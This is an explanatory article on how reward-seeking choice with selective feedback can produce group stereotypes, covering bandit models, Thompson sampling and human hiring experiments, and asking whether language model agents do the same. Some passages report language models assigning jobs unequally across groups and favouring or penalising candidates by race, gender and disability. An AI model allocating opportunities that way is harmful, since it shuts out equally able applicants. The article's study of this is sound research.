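# Do language model agents form group biases from their own task history, and does the exploration account of stereotypes predict when?

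## How can a decision-maker's own choices distort what it learns about groups?

Group bias means treating or judging groups differently when they do not differ in the matter at hand. Psychologists have traced it to prejudice, the limits of human attention and the society people grow up in. A more recent theory, the exploration account, holds that it can also arise when people who want good results repeat the choices that worked early, and so learn little about the groups they passed over. Since late 2025, researchers have asked whether this also happens to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, when they make a long series of decisions about people.

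### A manager who sees only her own hires

*Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence* (Bai, Griffiths and Fiske, 2025) describes a manager who fills jobs one at a time with applicants from several groups. Members of every group are equally likely to succeed in every job, and most do, but she does not know this. She first hires a garbage collector, choosing someone from the blue group more or less at random, and the hire works out. She then hires a doctor from the blue group and happens to get one of the few people who fail. When she next needs a veterinarian, a job she sees as similar to a doctor's, she tries the yellow group, and that person does well. After three hires she has a reason to prefer blues for collecting garbage and yellows for medicine, although the groups are equally good at both.

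Hiring more people may not correct an employer's mistaken beliefs, because she sees only how the people she hired turned out. This problem, called selective feedback, also makes lending decisions hard to evaluate. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls working with a microlending company whose data showed whether approved borrowers repaid. Applicants whom the loan officers had turned down received no loan, so there was no repayment to observe. A lender can therefore identify a bad approval when the borrower defaults, but it can't observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

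The manager is therefore more likely to correct an overestimate of a group than an underestimate. If she thinks too well of a group, she hires more of its members, and their results lower her estimate. If she thinks too badly of it, she stops hiring from it and gets no new results that could raise her estimate. Denrell (2005), in *Why Most People Disapprove of Me*, used this reasoning to explain why bad first impressions of individuals last longer than good ones. Lepage (2024), in *Experience-Based Discrimination*, built it into an economic model of employers who are unsure how productive one group is, and found support for the model's main predictions in an experimental labor market.

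In *Learning to Discriminate on the Job*, Benson and Lepage (2025) studied real managers using a large American retailer's records from 2009 to 2016, which covered around a million workers and more than 27,000 managers. They treated a hire who left quickly as a bad experience for the manager and one who stayed unusually long as a good one. Managers who had bad early experiences with Black hires later hired fewer Black workers. They estimate that first experiences alone lowered later Black hiring by 7.3%, or about 1,000 hires a year across the firm, even though good and bad experiences were about as common with Black hires as with white ones. Managers responded to their own hires and apparently ignored those of colleagues in the same store.

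Prejudice that the managers already had could produce some of this. Benson and Lepage do not rule out that it existed, but they argue that it cannot explain the pattern they found. Prejudiced managers should have taken longer to make their first Black hire, and their bad experiences with Black workers should have come in runs, but the records show neither.

### Exploring and exploiting

The manager can fill each vacancy from the group that looks best so far, which is exploiting, or try a group she knows less about in order to learn, which is exploring. Exploring may lose her a good hire today, but without it she may miss knowledge that would have improved many later hires.

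Computer scientists study this dilemma as the bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, dates research on the problem to 1933. A gambler faces several machines with unknown pay-off rates, plays one at a time, and sees only what that machine pays. The problem is hard because the gambler doesn't learn what the other machines would have paid. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) contrasts this with learning with full feedback, where the learner finds out after every round what reward each option would have given. A manager with full feedback would learn how every applicant would have done, so she could hire from only one group and still learn about the others.

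Greedy choice is the extreme case of exploiting, in which the decision-maker always takes the option with the highest current estimate. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) explains that when every result is either a success or a failure, an option that fails its first trial is never chosen again, because any option with at least one success has a higher average. Suppose a greedy manager tries one person from each of four groups, and nine people in ten succeed whatever their group. The chance that at least one group fails its first trial is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. The manager would then stop hiring from that group after a single failure, even though its members are as likely to succeed as anyone else.

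The same paper finds that greedy choice still earns high rewards when there are very many options, because the learner then explores a good deal without setting out to. When all groups succeed equally often, as in the manager's town, neglecting some of them harms their applicants but not the manager, since every hire has the same chance of success. Trying the neglected groups would not hurt her either, on average, but she does not know this, so turning away from a group whose hires have done well seems risky to her.

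*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) shows how much exploring matters in practice by comparing two programs for choosing whom a Fortune 500 company should interview. One picked the applicants with the best predicted chance of being hired and updated its predictions as results came in. The other gave extra credit for uncertainty, so between two applicants with equal predictions it picked the one whose prediction was less certain. Under the company's own recruiters, 9.4% of interviewees were Black or Hispanic. The first program would have cut that share to 4.2%, and the second would have raised it to 24.3%. By one estimate, the company would have hired 32% of the first program's choices and 27% of the second's, compared with 10% of the recruiters'. The gap between 32% and 27% gives a rough idea of how much exploring can lower the share of interviewees who are hired.

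These programs learned from the company's past data, in which some groups were already scarce. The exploration account makes the stronger claim that false impressions can form even without any initial imbalance between groups. *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes* (Bai et al., 2022) first set out this account. Older explanations attribute stereotypes to people's wish to favor their own group or defend its rank, to limits of memory and attention, to samples in which one group is larger or easier to meet than another, or, most controversially, to real differences between groups. The exploration account assumes only that a decision-maker seeks good results and sees just the results of her own choices. It does not rule out the other causes, but it does not depend on them.

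### Uneven jobs, false beliefs and inherited bias

The word "bias" can refer to an uneven allocation, a false belief or a bias the decision-maker had before the task began. The evidence about language models is hard to interpret without distinguishing the three.

If the manager gives most medical posts to yellows and most garbage rounds to blues, the allocation is uneven even if she has no beliefs about either group and is simply repeating what worked. A false belief is a mistaken estimate, for instance that blues would succeed as doctors half the time when the true figure is nine in ten. A colleague who has never allocated a job might form such a belief after reading the manager's files. An uneven allocation can also lead to a false belief, because people who see that most garbage collectors are blues may conclude that blues are fit for little else, and the manager may come to agree with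 them.

Researchers have to measure choices and beliefs about groups separately because the two can differ. Bai et al. recorded how unevenly people chose among invented groups, then asked them how many times out of 100 a member of each group would bring a reward. Work on language models leans toward the first kind of measure. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave models a hiring game from this psychological research and based their main measures entirely on the jobs the models assigned. They describe the result as allocational bias, an unequal distribution of opportunities, and distinguish it from representational bias, which concerns how a system portrays a group. Uneven job assignments are good evidence of allocational bias but, on their own, weak evidence that the model has a mistaken view of any group.

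People absorb inherited bias from their culture rather than from the task, and it can affect what they later learn from experience. *Transmission of societal stereotypes to individual-level prejudice through instrumental learning* reports that, across six studies, stereotypes people had only read about set their first expectations of a group and then influenced how they updated their views of its members. Participants could keep the stereotypes from influencing their stated decisions about whom to trust, but not from influencing the preferences they formed by interacting with people.

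A language model can inherit bias from the text it learned from and from later training. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) examined 29 models and found that they favored female and Black candidates and penalized disabled ones. These effects were small after pre-training, when a model learns to predict large amounts of text, and grew in post-training, when developers shape it into an assistant. A model's inherited bias can therefore favor different groups from those favored by the society that wrote the text.

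Inherited bias can also combine with newly formed bias. A manager who arrives with a low opinion of blues will try few of them, and this selective feedback will give her little chance to correct her opinion. With real groups, it is very hard to tell afterwards how much of her bias she brought with her and how much she formed on the job. The experiments therefore use groups with made-up names, about which nobody has an opinion yet. Repeating the experiment from scratch also helps separate the two kinds of bias. With an inherited preference, the same group should get the same jobs in every run, whereas a preference that grew out of early luck should favor different groups in different runs.

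### How an agent's past choices reach it

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. Its behavior depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and on its context, its current input text. A language model agent is a language model run in a loop with other software. The model outputs a choice, the software carries it out and adds the outcome to the context, and the model uses the longer context to produce its next choice.

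In the usual setup, the model's weights stay fixed during the task, but the agent's behavior can still change a great deal because models pick up patterns from examples in their context. Researchers call this in-context learning. The agent's task history, the record of its earlier choices and their outcomes, is one more set of examples. Wu and colleagues supplied it in the simplest way, as a continuing dialogue in which earlier hires and their results stayed in the context as each new vacancy came up. Other agents keep notes in a file or database and read some of them back later, so a record can outlast the conversation that produced it.

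What the agent can learn in round twenty depends on whom it hired in the first nineteen rounds. In the hiring game, four people apply for each job, one from each group. By the twentieth job, the context contains nineteen choices and their outcomes, but no information about how the 57 rejected applicants would have done. The manager has the same problem, but she relies on fallible memory, while the agent has the full list of its hires as text. This difference may matter, because the agent could in principle count how few times it had tried each group. Whether it does so is an empirical question. Because this kind of bias comes from the task history, deleting that history would leave the model with only whatever it inherited.

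### What a prediction of "when" has to name

The exploration account fits almost any lopsided result after the fact, because one can always say that the decision-maker settled early and explored too little. To use the account to predict when a bias will appear, researchers have to name a condition that someone can change and state beforehand which way the bias will move.

Three conditions should affect how biased a decision-maker becomes, and the best known is the success rate. If most hires succeed, an early choice is likely to look good and there seems little to gain from trying other groups, so bias should be strong. If most hires fail, the decision-maker has to keep looking and should end up with a more even sample. Bias should also shrink when a bonus for hiring from seldom-tried groups encourages exploration, or when some groups are unavailable at random, since the decision-maker must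 then sometimes hire from groups it would have ignored. Bai and colleagues derived these three predictions from simulations before testing them on people.

The account's prediction about task length depends on which kind of decision-maker is assumed. One that plans ahead has more reason to explore at the start of a long task, since it will have more rounds in which to use what it finds. A greedy one ignores how many rounds remain, and in a longer task it may only gather more evidence about its favorite.

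In *The road not taken*, Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026) had people draw balls from two bags with identical contents, after a rigged opening meant to make one bag seem better. They predicted in advance that the false preference would last where good outcomes were frequent and fade where they were rare. This prediction failed among people who could win money or win nothing, who showed no lasting bias. The bias did persist when the outcomes were a loss or no loss. Because the experimenters planted the preference, and it concerned bags rather than groups of people, the result leaves open whether biases form in the way the exploration account describes. It does suggest that a high success rate may not be enough to sustain a bias, and that it can matter whether people are pursuing gains or avoiding losses.

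## How does reward-seeking leave a false impression uncorrected?

The predictions about success rates, bonuses and unavailable groups come from a small mathematical model in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result from Locally Adaptive Exploration* (2022). Bai, Fiske and Griffiths looked for the minimum conditions under which a decision-maker forms a false impression of groups that do not differ. Their model has only an agent, here a short computer program, that tries to collect as many rewards as possible over a series of choices.

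### Four equal groups and forty choices

In each of 40 rounds, the agent picks a member of one of four groups to help it. The agent earns one point if that person helps and nothing otherwise. The probability that the person helps, θ (theta), is 0.9 for every group, but the agent isn't told this.

For each group, the agent keeps a beta distribution, Beta(α, β), over the possible values of θ. This is a probability distribution between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on the two numbers α and β. Every group starts at Beta(1, 1), which is flat, so the agent initially treats all success rates as equally plausible. The agent adds 1 to a group's α after each success and 1 to its β after each failure. It estimates the group's success rate as the mean of the distribution, α/(α + β).

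All four estimates therefore start at 0.5. If the agent picks the red group and succeeds, red's distribution becomes Beta(2, 1) and its estimate rises to 0.67. A second success would raise the estimate to 0.75, while a failure would bring it back to 0.5. The other three groups stay at 0.5 because the agent has no results from them.

The agent uses Thompson sampling, so it picks each group with the probability that the group is the best one, given the evidence so far. It draws one random value from each group's distribution and picks the group with the highest draw. A group with a lower estimate can still be picked, especially if the agent knows little about it, because a wide distribution sometimes produces a high draw.

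An early success at first makes a group only moderately more likely to be chosen again. Each group has a 25% chance of being the first choice. If red is chosen and succeeds, its chance of being chosen next rises to 40%, and each other group's chance falls to 20%. If red fails on that first trial, its chance falls to 10%. After n successes and no failures, red's chance is (n + 1)/(n + 4), which is 50% after two successes and 79% after ten.

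After one success with red, this agent is still more likely to try another group next than to return to red. The model therefore does not require greedy exploitation, and evidence that a decision-maker explores a little does not refute the account. Thompson sampling is also a respected method with mathematical guarantees on its performance. In the supplement, Bai, Fiske and Griffiths computed the best possible strategy for a game of exactly 40 rounds by working backward from the last one. That strategy was much more likely than Thompson sampling to stay with a single group.

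They ran the main simulation 50 times. The agent tended to concentrate on one group and rate it above the others, and luck decided which group that was. Three comparisons help to explain the result:

- When the agent picked groups at random, it met them about equally often and estimated their success rates more accurately. This rules out the possibility that 40 rounds are simply too few to learn about four groups.
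- When the groups really differed, with success rates of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, Thompson sampling found the best group and estimated most of the rates well. The same method that misleads the agent about equal groups works well when there is a clearly best one to find.
- When one group started at Beta(10, 1), as if the agent had already seen nine successes from it, the agent settled on that group faster. Its chance of being the first choice was 77% instead of 25%.

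### The purely greedy case

Suppose a greedy agent starts with a random group and leaves it only when its estimate of that group's success rate falls below 0.5, its estimate for the groups it has not tried. After S successes and F failures, the estimate is (1 + S)/(2 + S + F), which is below 0.5 exactly when F is larger than S. The agent therefore leaves as soon as failures outnumber successes.

Let q be the probability that this ever happens. The first choice fails with probability 1 − θ, and the agent leaves at once. With probability θ it succeeds, and failures then have to make up two steps, one to draw level and one to move ahead. Each step has the same probability, q, so

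q = (1 − θ) + θq².

The solutions are q = 1, which applies when θ is 0.5 or less, and q = (1 − θ)/θ, which applies when θ is above 0.5. The agent is therefore certain to leave its first group eventually if θ is 0.5 or less, but at θ = 0.9 it has only a 1 in 9 chance of ever leaving.

| Success rate of every group | Leaves after one choice | Ever leaves the first group | Still with the first group after 40 choices |
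|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | 11% | 89% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 43% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 100% | 13% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 100% | Almost never |

When rewards are common, successes quickly give a group a lead that later failures rarely erase. At θ = 0.9, an agent whose first choice succeeds has only a 1 in 81 chance of ever leaving that group. When rewards are rare, the agent soon moves on, staying with its first group for an average of 1.25 choices at θ = 0.1. After failures with all four groups, it returns to whichever looks least bad, and further failures soon send it elsewhere. Its choices therefore spread across the groups without deliberate exploration.

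The 0.5 threshold comes from what the agent expects of an untried group. If the agent instead expected untried groups to have a success rate of 0.9, it would eventually leave a first group with a success rate of 0.8, because its estimate for that group would settle near 0.8. A setting is therefore reward-rich here when results are better than the decision-maker expects from the alternatives. To predict how a decision-maker will respond to a success rate, researchers also need to know its initial expectations.

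Thompson sampling has no such sharp threshold. When Bai, Fiske and Griffiths varied the shared success rate from 0.1 to 0.9, higher rates produced more uneven choices and larger differences between the estimates. Harris, Fiedler and colleagues had already argued in *Biased Preferences Through Exploitation* (2020) that frequent rewards preserve a planted preference, which is the idea behind the later two-bag experiment. In the newer model, an early success can create a preference even if none was planted.

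### Ignorance and the hot stove

The agent can underestimate a group because it has never tried the group, or because the group failed early and the agent then avoided it. The second error is called the hot-stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will not sit on a cold one either.

At θ = 0.9, a greedy agent's more common error comes from a lack of data. In eight out of nine runs it stays with its first group forever, so its estimates for the other three remain at 0.5, which is far too low even though nobody from those groups has ever failed. The agent's distributions for these groups are still flat because it has no data on them. A researcher who asked only for a single estimate could easily mistake the starting value of 0.5 for a low rating based on experience.

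Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, found that the hot-stove effect biases choices against risky and new options in particular, and that slower or less precise learning and less reliable memory all weaken it. However, these also make people more likely to persist with options that really are bad. If the same reasoning applies to judgments about groups, a decision-maker that remembers early failures perfectly could be more prone to the hot-stove effect than a forgetful one.

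In work on impressions of individuals, Denrell (2005) adds that a bad first impression is more likely to change when people keep meeting whether or not they like each other, for instance because they live or work nearby. These meetings keep producing new evidence. Making a decision-maker's favorite group unavailable should help for the same reason.

The hot-stove effect does not require full avoidance, which matters here because Thompson sampling rarely abandons a group completely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows this with an option whose results vary around a true average of zero. A learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. A first average of +1 shrinks, on average, to about +0.17 after ten more samples, while a first average of −1 shrinks only to −0.67 after one. Learners calculate their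 averages correctly, but because good first impressions get more correction than bad ones, the final average across many learners is −0.14, and 59% of learners end up below zero.

Le Mens and Denrell (2011), in *Rational Learning and Information Sampling*, proved that systematic errors can arise even when people process their information perfectly and know how their own choices produced it. Denrell's later paper explains that such learners' beliefs are correct on average if the true values are distributed as the learners assume at the start. The learners can still be biased in the sense that most of them underestimate the option, while a minority overestimate it by more.

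The same point limits what the 2022 model shows. Its agent starts with an estimated success rate of 0.5 for every group, but every group actually succeeds 90% of the time. The agent underestimates untried groups both because it hasn't explored them and because its starting estimate was too low. If every group succeeded half the time, its estimates of untried groups would be correct, though it could still choose some groups more often than others.

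### How groups come to look suited to different jobs

The 2022 model can make one group look better than another, but many stereotypes involve two dimensions, which psychologists call competence and warmth. Bai and colleagues point out that Americans tend to see Russians as competent but untrustworthy, and Canadians as both competent and friendly. The 2025 model, which formalizes the story of the manager, produces both dimensions by giving jobs features and letting the agent apply what it learns from one job to similar ones.

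In the simulations by Bai and colleagues, each job has a status score and a trust score, each either +1 or −1. Doctors score (+1, +1), lawyers (+1, −1), childcare aides (−1, +1) and janitors (−1, −1). For each group, the agent learns two weights, w₁ for status and w₂ for trust. Its predicted chance that a member of the group will succeed is

1/(1 + e^−(w₁ × status + w₂ × trust)).

The weights start centered on zero, which gives every group a predicted chance of 50% in every job. After each result, the agent updates the weights for the group it hired. It chooses by Thompson sampling, as before. The weights can be read as the agent's impression of the group, with the status weight standing for competence and the trust weight for warmth.

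Suppose a blue applicant succeeds as a garbage collector, a job with the same scores as a janitor. Under the model's starting assumptions, the most probable value of both blue weights moves from 0 to about −0.34. Blue applicants' predicted chance of success is now 66% in jobs like garbage collecting, 50% for lawyers and childcare aides, and 34% for doctors. They are now less attractive candidates for a doctor's job than applicants from an untried group, although no blue doctor has failed.

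This happens because the agent has no separate weight for how good a group is at jobs in general. Bai and colleagues gave all groups the same baseline because they assumed no overall differences between them, so a success in one type of job always counts against the group in the opposite type. Some of the sorting therefore comes from how the agent generalizes, as well as from selective feedback. If the agent kept a separate record for each type of job, one lucky group could dominate all four types. When job types share features, success in janitors' jobs pushes a group away from doctors' jobs, which makes room for another group there. Whether people or language models generalize this way has to be tested.

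In 100 simulated games of 40 rounds, the adaptive agents spread groups across jobs much less evenly than agents that chose at random. Entropy, which ranges from 0 when all hires fall into one combination of group and job type to about 2.77 when they are spread equally over all 16, was 0.645 lower for the adaptive agents. Their weights for the four groups also differed more, so the groups had come to differ in apparent warmth and competence.

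### If the groups are equal, who loses?

There is a natural objection to calling exploration "costly" in this account. Researchers measure the cost of poor choices as regret, the expected difference between the rewards from always picking the best option and the rewards the agent actually gets. Over T rounds,

R(T) = E[Σ(reward from the best group − reward from the chosen group)].

When every group succeeds 90% of the time, each term in the regret averages 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. The agent can expect 36 points from 40 rounds whether it always picks a favorite group or explores by rotating among all four or choosing at random. *Stable Thompson Sampling* (2025) notes that when two options are identical, every algorithm has zero regret, so regret doesn't show how an algorithm divides its choices.

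As with the manager, the agent only seems to lose reward by exploring. After ten successes with one group, its estimate is 0.92 for that group and 0.5 for an untried one, so switching appears to give up 0.42 points in the next round.

This answers part of the objection, but if every division of choices earns the same, seeking reward cannot by itself require an uneven one. *A Closer Look at the Worst-case Behavior of Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms* (Kalvit and Zeevi, 2021) shows that how evenly an agent divides its choices depends heavily on its method of choosing. The paper compares Thompson sampling with upper confidence bound (UCB), which adds an allowance for uncertainty to each option's average reward and picks the highest total. The allowance is larger for options the agent has seldom tried. With two identical options and 10,000 choices, UCB usually divided its choices about equally,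 while Thompson sampling could give one option anything from almost none of the choices to almost all of them.

Both are standard methods for earning high rewards. The exploration account therefore shows that some good ways of seeking reward are enough to produce group bias, but not that reward-seeking in general produces it. To predict what a particular decision-maker will do, we need to know something about how it chooses.

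The clear losers are the applicants the agent passes over. In one example from the 2025 simulations, all groups succeeded around 90% of the time in every type of job, but the agent gave one group all 100 low-status, low-trust jobs and only 6 of the 300 others. Members of that group were almost shut out of three types of work they could do equally well.

The employer can also lose when the groups differ. In another example, each type of job had one best group, which succeeded around 90% of the time, while the others succeeded around 80% of the time. For three of the four job types, the agent gave nearly all the work to a group that was 8 or 9 percentage points worse than the best. When the success rates were 90% and 10%, it found the best group for every type. Small real differences can therefore be the most misleading, because the agent may settle on a clear favorite that isn't the best.

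Research on greedy choice suggests that such losses are common. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first general proofs that greedy choice can fail in bandit problems. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) studied successive decision-makers who each make a few choices after seeing all earlier results. Each has some reason to explore, because a discovery could improve their remaining choices. There is still a positive chance that they collectively abandon the better option for good, and the expected total loss grows in proportion to time. In the manager's case, a succession of managers with short tenures could fail to correct a mistake even if each explored a little and left complete records.

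### Does a longer task correct the error?

In the model, more rounds do not simply reduce bias, even though they give the agent more chances to learn. Their effect is easiest to work out when every choice succeeds. In that case, after t choices, Thompson sampling picks a group it has already chosen S times with probability (1 + S)/(4 + t).

This is the same process as drawing a colored ball from an urn and putting it back with another of the same color, starting with one ball of each of four colors. Colors drawn early become more likely to be drawn again. The shares eventually settle, but they have no tendency to return to equality. On average, the most favored group ends up with 52% of the choices and the least favored with 6%.

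Comparing Thompson sampling with random choice over the same number of rounds separates this effect from chance. Concentration can be measured by the sum of the squared shares, which is 0.25 when four groups have equal shares and 1 when one group has everything. After n choices, its expected value is 0.4 + 0.6/n under Thompson sampling and 0.25 + 0.75/n under random choice. The gap is 0.15 × (1 − 1/n), which is 0.135 after 10 choices, 0.146 after 40 and 0.149 after 100, so most of the gap appears in the first ten choices.

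At a success rate of 0.9, failures make the calculation harder, but the simulations give a similar result. After 100 rounds, Bai, Fiske and Griffiths's simulated agent still favored one group, and only its estimate of that group had come close to 0.9. Kalvit and Zeevi's results show that large inequalities can last for thousands of rounds.

An agent that uses Thompson sampling could end a long task with accurate beliefs about the groups but a very uneven allocation among them. It always has some chance of choosing each group, so it slowly gathers evidence about the neglected ones and its estimates of them move toward the truth. A greedy agent in a reward-rich setting would usually correct neither its beliefs nor its allocation, while an agent that uses UCB would tend to even out its choices.

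### Six predictions

The account, in the form that uses Thompson sampling, makes these predictions about groups that do not differ:

1. **Free choice against random assignment.** Decision-makers who choose for themselves should spread their choices less evenly, and see larger differences between groups, than those who receive groups at random. Only the record of choices and results matters in the model, so someone who watches another person's choices and results should form the same beliefs as the person who made them.

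2. **Success rate.** Bias should grow as success becomes more common. The effect should also depend on what the decision-maker expects from groups it has not tried, with high expectations encouraging it to explore.

3. **Exploration bonus.** Extra reward for seldom-chosen groups should make choices more even, and a larger bonus should have a larger effect. The simulated bonus was proportional to 1/√(1 + N), where N is the number of times the agent had already chosen that group for that type of job. At the basic rate, an untried group earned a bonus of 1 point and a group chosen twice earned 0.58.

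4. **Forced unavailability.** Bias should shrink as groups become unavailable at random more often. If two of the four groups are unavailable in 90% of rounds, the decision-maker cannot choose its favorite in about 45% of rounds.

5. **Prior bias.** An initial preference should make the decision-maker settle faster, and on the same group each time. It should last where success is common and fade where success is rare. With a Beta(10, 1) start for its favorite, a greedy agent has about a 1 in 3.5 billion chance of ever leaving that group at a success rate of 0.9. At a rate of 0.1, it leaves after 12.5 choices on average.

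6. **Longer tasks.** Uneven choices should appear early and then level off, so a longer task should not remove them. False beliefs about neglected groups should fade slowly as evidence accumulates. If choices become steadily more even as the task goes on, the decision-maker is probably using a method that explores more deliberately than Thompson sampling.

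## Do people behave as the account says?

Bai and colleagues turned their 2022 model into an online game and had 2,404 people play it in two experiments. Players started a small business in an invented place called Toma City. In each of 40 rounds, they picked a helper from one of four invented groups, the Tufas, Aimas, Rekus and Wekis, and earned a point worth one cent if that person helped. In the versions that test the account, members of every group helped 90% of the time. After the last round, players estimated how many times out of 100 a member of each group would earn them a point, and rated each group's warmth and competence.

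### Free choice and random meetings

Experiment 1 split 399 people across eight versions of the game, so the most important comparison includes only 100 of them. Of these, 55 chose their own helpers. For the other 45, the program picked ten helpers from each group.

The choosers met their favorite group about 22 times and the others about 10, 7 and 5 times. (These published averages add up to 44 instead of 40, so they must be approximate.) Squaring each group's share of a person's choices and adding the squares gives 0.48 on average, compared with 0.25 for equal shares. Thompson sampling averages about 0.42 after 40 choices if every choice succeeds, so people concentrated their choices about as much as the model did. People also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.27, so some stayed with one group almost throughout while others spread their choices fairly evenly.

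Beliefs are a better test than choices, because the program made the choices in the random condition but everyone formed their own impressions. People who chose their helpers gave the four groups average ratings of 86, 67, 57 and 42 out of 100, while people who met helpers at random gave them 93, 88, 83 and 76. The true value was 90 for every group.

Luck can account for the 17-point gap in the random condition. The averages appear to be taken after ranking each person's groups from best to worst, so some gap would show up even if nobody had a real preference. If ten members of each group succeed independently 90% of the time, the luckiest group will beat the unluckiest by about 18 percentage points on average. People who remembered what they had seen would report about the gap found in the random condition. The choosers' gap was larger, at 44 points.

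The choosers' average of 42 for the lowest group is also below the 50 that the model's agent gives to a group it has never tried. Some of these people must either have expected less of unfamiliar groups than the agent does or have formed a bad opinion of this group. They gave a single number without saying how sure they were, so a low rating could reflect either ignorance or dislike.

Other versions of the game mostly went as the model predicted. When the groups really differed, people tended to find the best one and estimated the rates more accurately, but they were still wrong about the group they met least. When the groups were equal but people had read beforehand that one was warmer and more competent than the others, their estimates differed between groups even more than those of people who had read nothing.

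### Watching someone else choose

People who choose their own helpers see an uneven sample and also control the choices, and either could affect what they believe. Experiment 2 separated the two with yoked controls, who watched another participant's choices and their outcomes. It had 2,005 participants, about 500 in each of four conditions. Every group again succeeded 90% of the time.

| Condition | Average estimates, best to worst | Spread of each person's estimates (standard deviation) |
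|---|---|---|
| Chose freely | 84, 72, 62, 52 | 12.9 |
| Watched another person's choices and outcomes | 89, 75, 65, 54 | 14.3 |
| Watched the same choices with the outcomes in random order | 91, 79, 70, 59 | 12.8 |
| Met helpers at random | 90, 84, 77, 68 | 8.8 |

Free choice again led to more uneven beliefs than random meetings, but it added only 4.1 points to the spread, compared with 11.4 in Experiment 1. The smaller figure is more trustworthy because this experiment had about ten times as many people in each condition.

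The model predicted that the watchers' estimates would match the choosers', but they were slightly more spread out, by 1.4 points (p = 0.037). Theories of active learning predict the opposite difference. The watchers rated all four groups higher than the choosers did, and the gap was largest for the favorite, which the watchers put at 89, almost exactly right, and the choosers at 84. Bai and colleagues suspect that the difference in spread arose because the choosers underrated their own favorite, but they did not test this. People evidently do not need to make the choices themselves, or defend them afterwards, to form a false impression.

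People choosing which group to meet tend to leave a group after a failure, so a group they met only once or twice has often had more than its share of bad luck (the hot-stove effect). Scrambling the outcomes lets the failures fall on any round, including rounds with the favorite, but each group still appears exactly as often as before. Scrambling lowered the spread from 5.5 points above the random condition to 3.9, so about 70% of the extra spread remained. Most of the false impression therefore seems to have come from how often people met each group, and less from the hot-stove effect.

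### Why would fewer meetings mean a lower rating?

The model's low starting estimate pulls down the rating of a rarely met group, but only a little once the agent has any experience with that group. With typical luck, the agent would estimate 0.79 for a group it had met five times and 0.86 for one it had met twenty times. People's estimates fell much further, although some people will have met their least favorite group far less often than the average suggests.

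The psychologist Klaus Fiedler offers another explanation. When one group is common and success is common, people tend to conclude that the two go together, even if every group succeeds at the same rate. Nine wins in twelve tries can feel better than three wins in four. This error, called a pseudocontingency, requires an uneven sample but no reward-seeking. Harris and colleagues, whose team included Fiedler, used it as one way to create a preference between two equal options.

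Both explanations predict that people will underrate groups they seldom meet when success is common. Their predictions would differ if people expected a 90% success rate from the start. The model's agent would then rate a rarely met group about as highly as its favorite, while a pseudocontingency would still lower the rating. Players gave their estimates only at the end of the game, so their initial expectations are unknown.

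In *Avoidance Begets Avoidance*, Allidina and Cunningham (2021) found across five studies that a few negative encounters could lead people to avoid a whole group. Avoiding the group cut off information that might have changed their minds, as the exploration account also holds. But the paper's computational models suggest that avoidance also reinforces itself, with each act making another more likely. Allidina and Cunningham report initial evidence that people can become more avoidant in this way without a matching change in their stated beliefs.

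The yoked controls can't rule out that avoidance reinforces itself. Watchers never avoided anyone, so their uneven beliefs must have come from the record. But the controls don't show whether watchers would then have chosen as unevenly as the original choosers. If avoidance does reinforce itself, they should have chosen less unevenly. The difference between beliefs and choices matters for correcting a bias, because better information about a neglected group might change what people say about it before it changes whom they pick.

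### Hiring for twenty jobs

For their 2025 research, Bai and colleagues moved the same four groups into a hiring game. They ran three studies with 1,310 participants in total. In the first, 100 people rated 24 real occupations, and the researchers kept the 20 that fell clearly into four types, such as high-status, high-trust jobs. The main experiment had 403 participants, and the remaining study tested ways of reducing the bias on 807 others.

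In the main experiment, participants worked as consultants to the mayor of Toma City. They filled 40 vacancies, one at a time, and earned a cent for each hire who suited the job. Every applicant had a 90% chance of being suitable, regardless of group or job. In the control condition, participants watched the mayor make random hires. Afterwards, participants in both conditions imagined 100 new applicants from each group and said how many they would recommend for each job. They also rated the groups on status, cooperation, competence and warmth.

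Participants who made their own hires sorted the groups unevenly. The entropy of their choices averaged 2.17 out of a maximum of about 2.77, compared with 2.65 for the mayor's random hires. This gap of 0.48 is about three-quarters of the gap between adaptive and random agents in the simulations.

The imagined applicants allow a fairer comparison, because people in both conditions made their own choices about them. Entropy was still 0.44 lower, or about 1.3 standard deviations, among those who had done their own hiring. People therefore carried the pattern over to applicants they had never seen.

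The effect on beliefs was weaker. On warmth and competence, the measure of how far apart people placed the groups was 1.86 for those who had done their own hiring and 1.53 for those who had watched the mayor, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. On status and cooperation, the figures were 2.64 and 1.89, about half a standard deviation apart. But people rated status by how economically successful each group seemed, and someone who had just hired Aimas as doctors and Rekus as janitors could answer by describing their own hires. The ratings of warmth and competence are better evidence that people had come to see the groups themselves differently.

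Bai and colleagues illustrate the result with Participant 153, who sent the Aimas to high-status, high-trust jobs, the Tufas to high-status, low-trust jobs, the Wekis to low-status, high-trust jobs and the Rekus to low-status, low-trust jobs. This person then described the Tufas as competent but not warm and the Wekis as warm but not competent. Participants also generalized from one job to similar ones, as the model does. For example, someone who had found Rekus to be good custodians might also make them cashiers and dishwashers without having tried any Rekus in those jobs.

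The average figures are weaker evidence of sorting by job type than this example suggests. The entropy is 1.39 when one group gets every job, with equal numbers of each type, and also when each group gets all the jobs of one type. A low score therefore shows that hires were uneven, but not which of these patterns occurred. The distance measure has a similar weakness, because it can be large when people think one group is good at everything and another at nothing.

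### Three ways to make people explore more

If people neglect groups because they think they would lose too much by trying them, changing how much they would lose should change what they do. In the third study, 807 people played either the normal hiring game or one of three altered versions.

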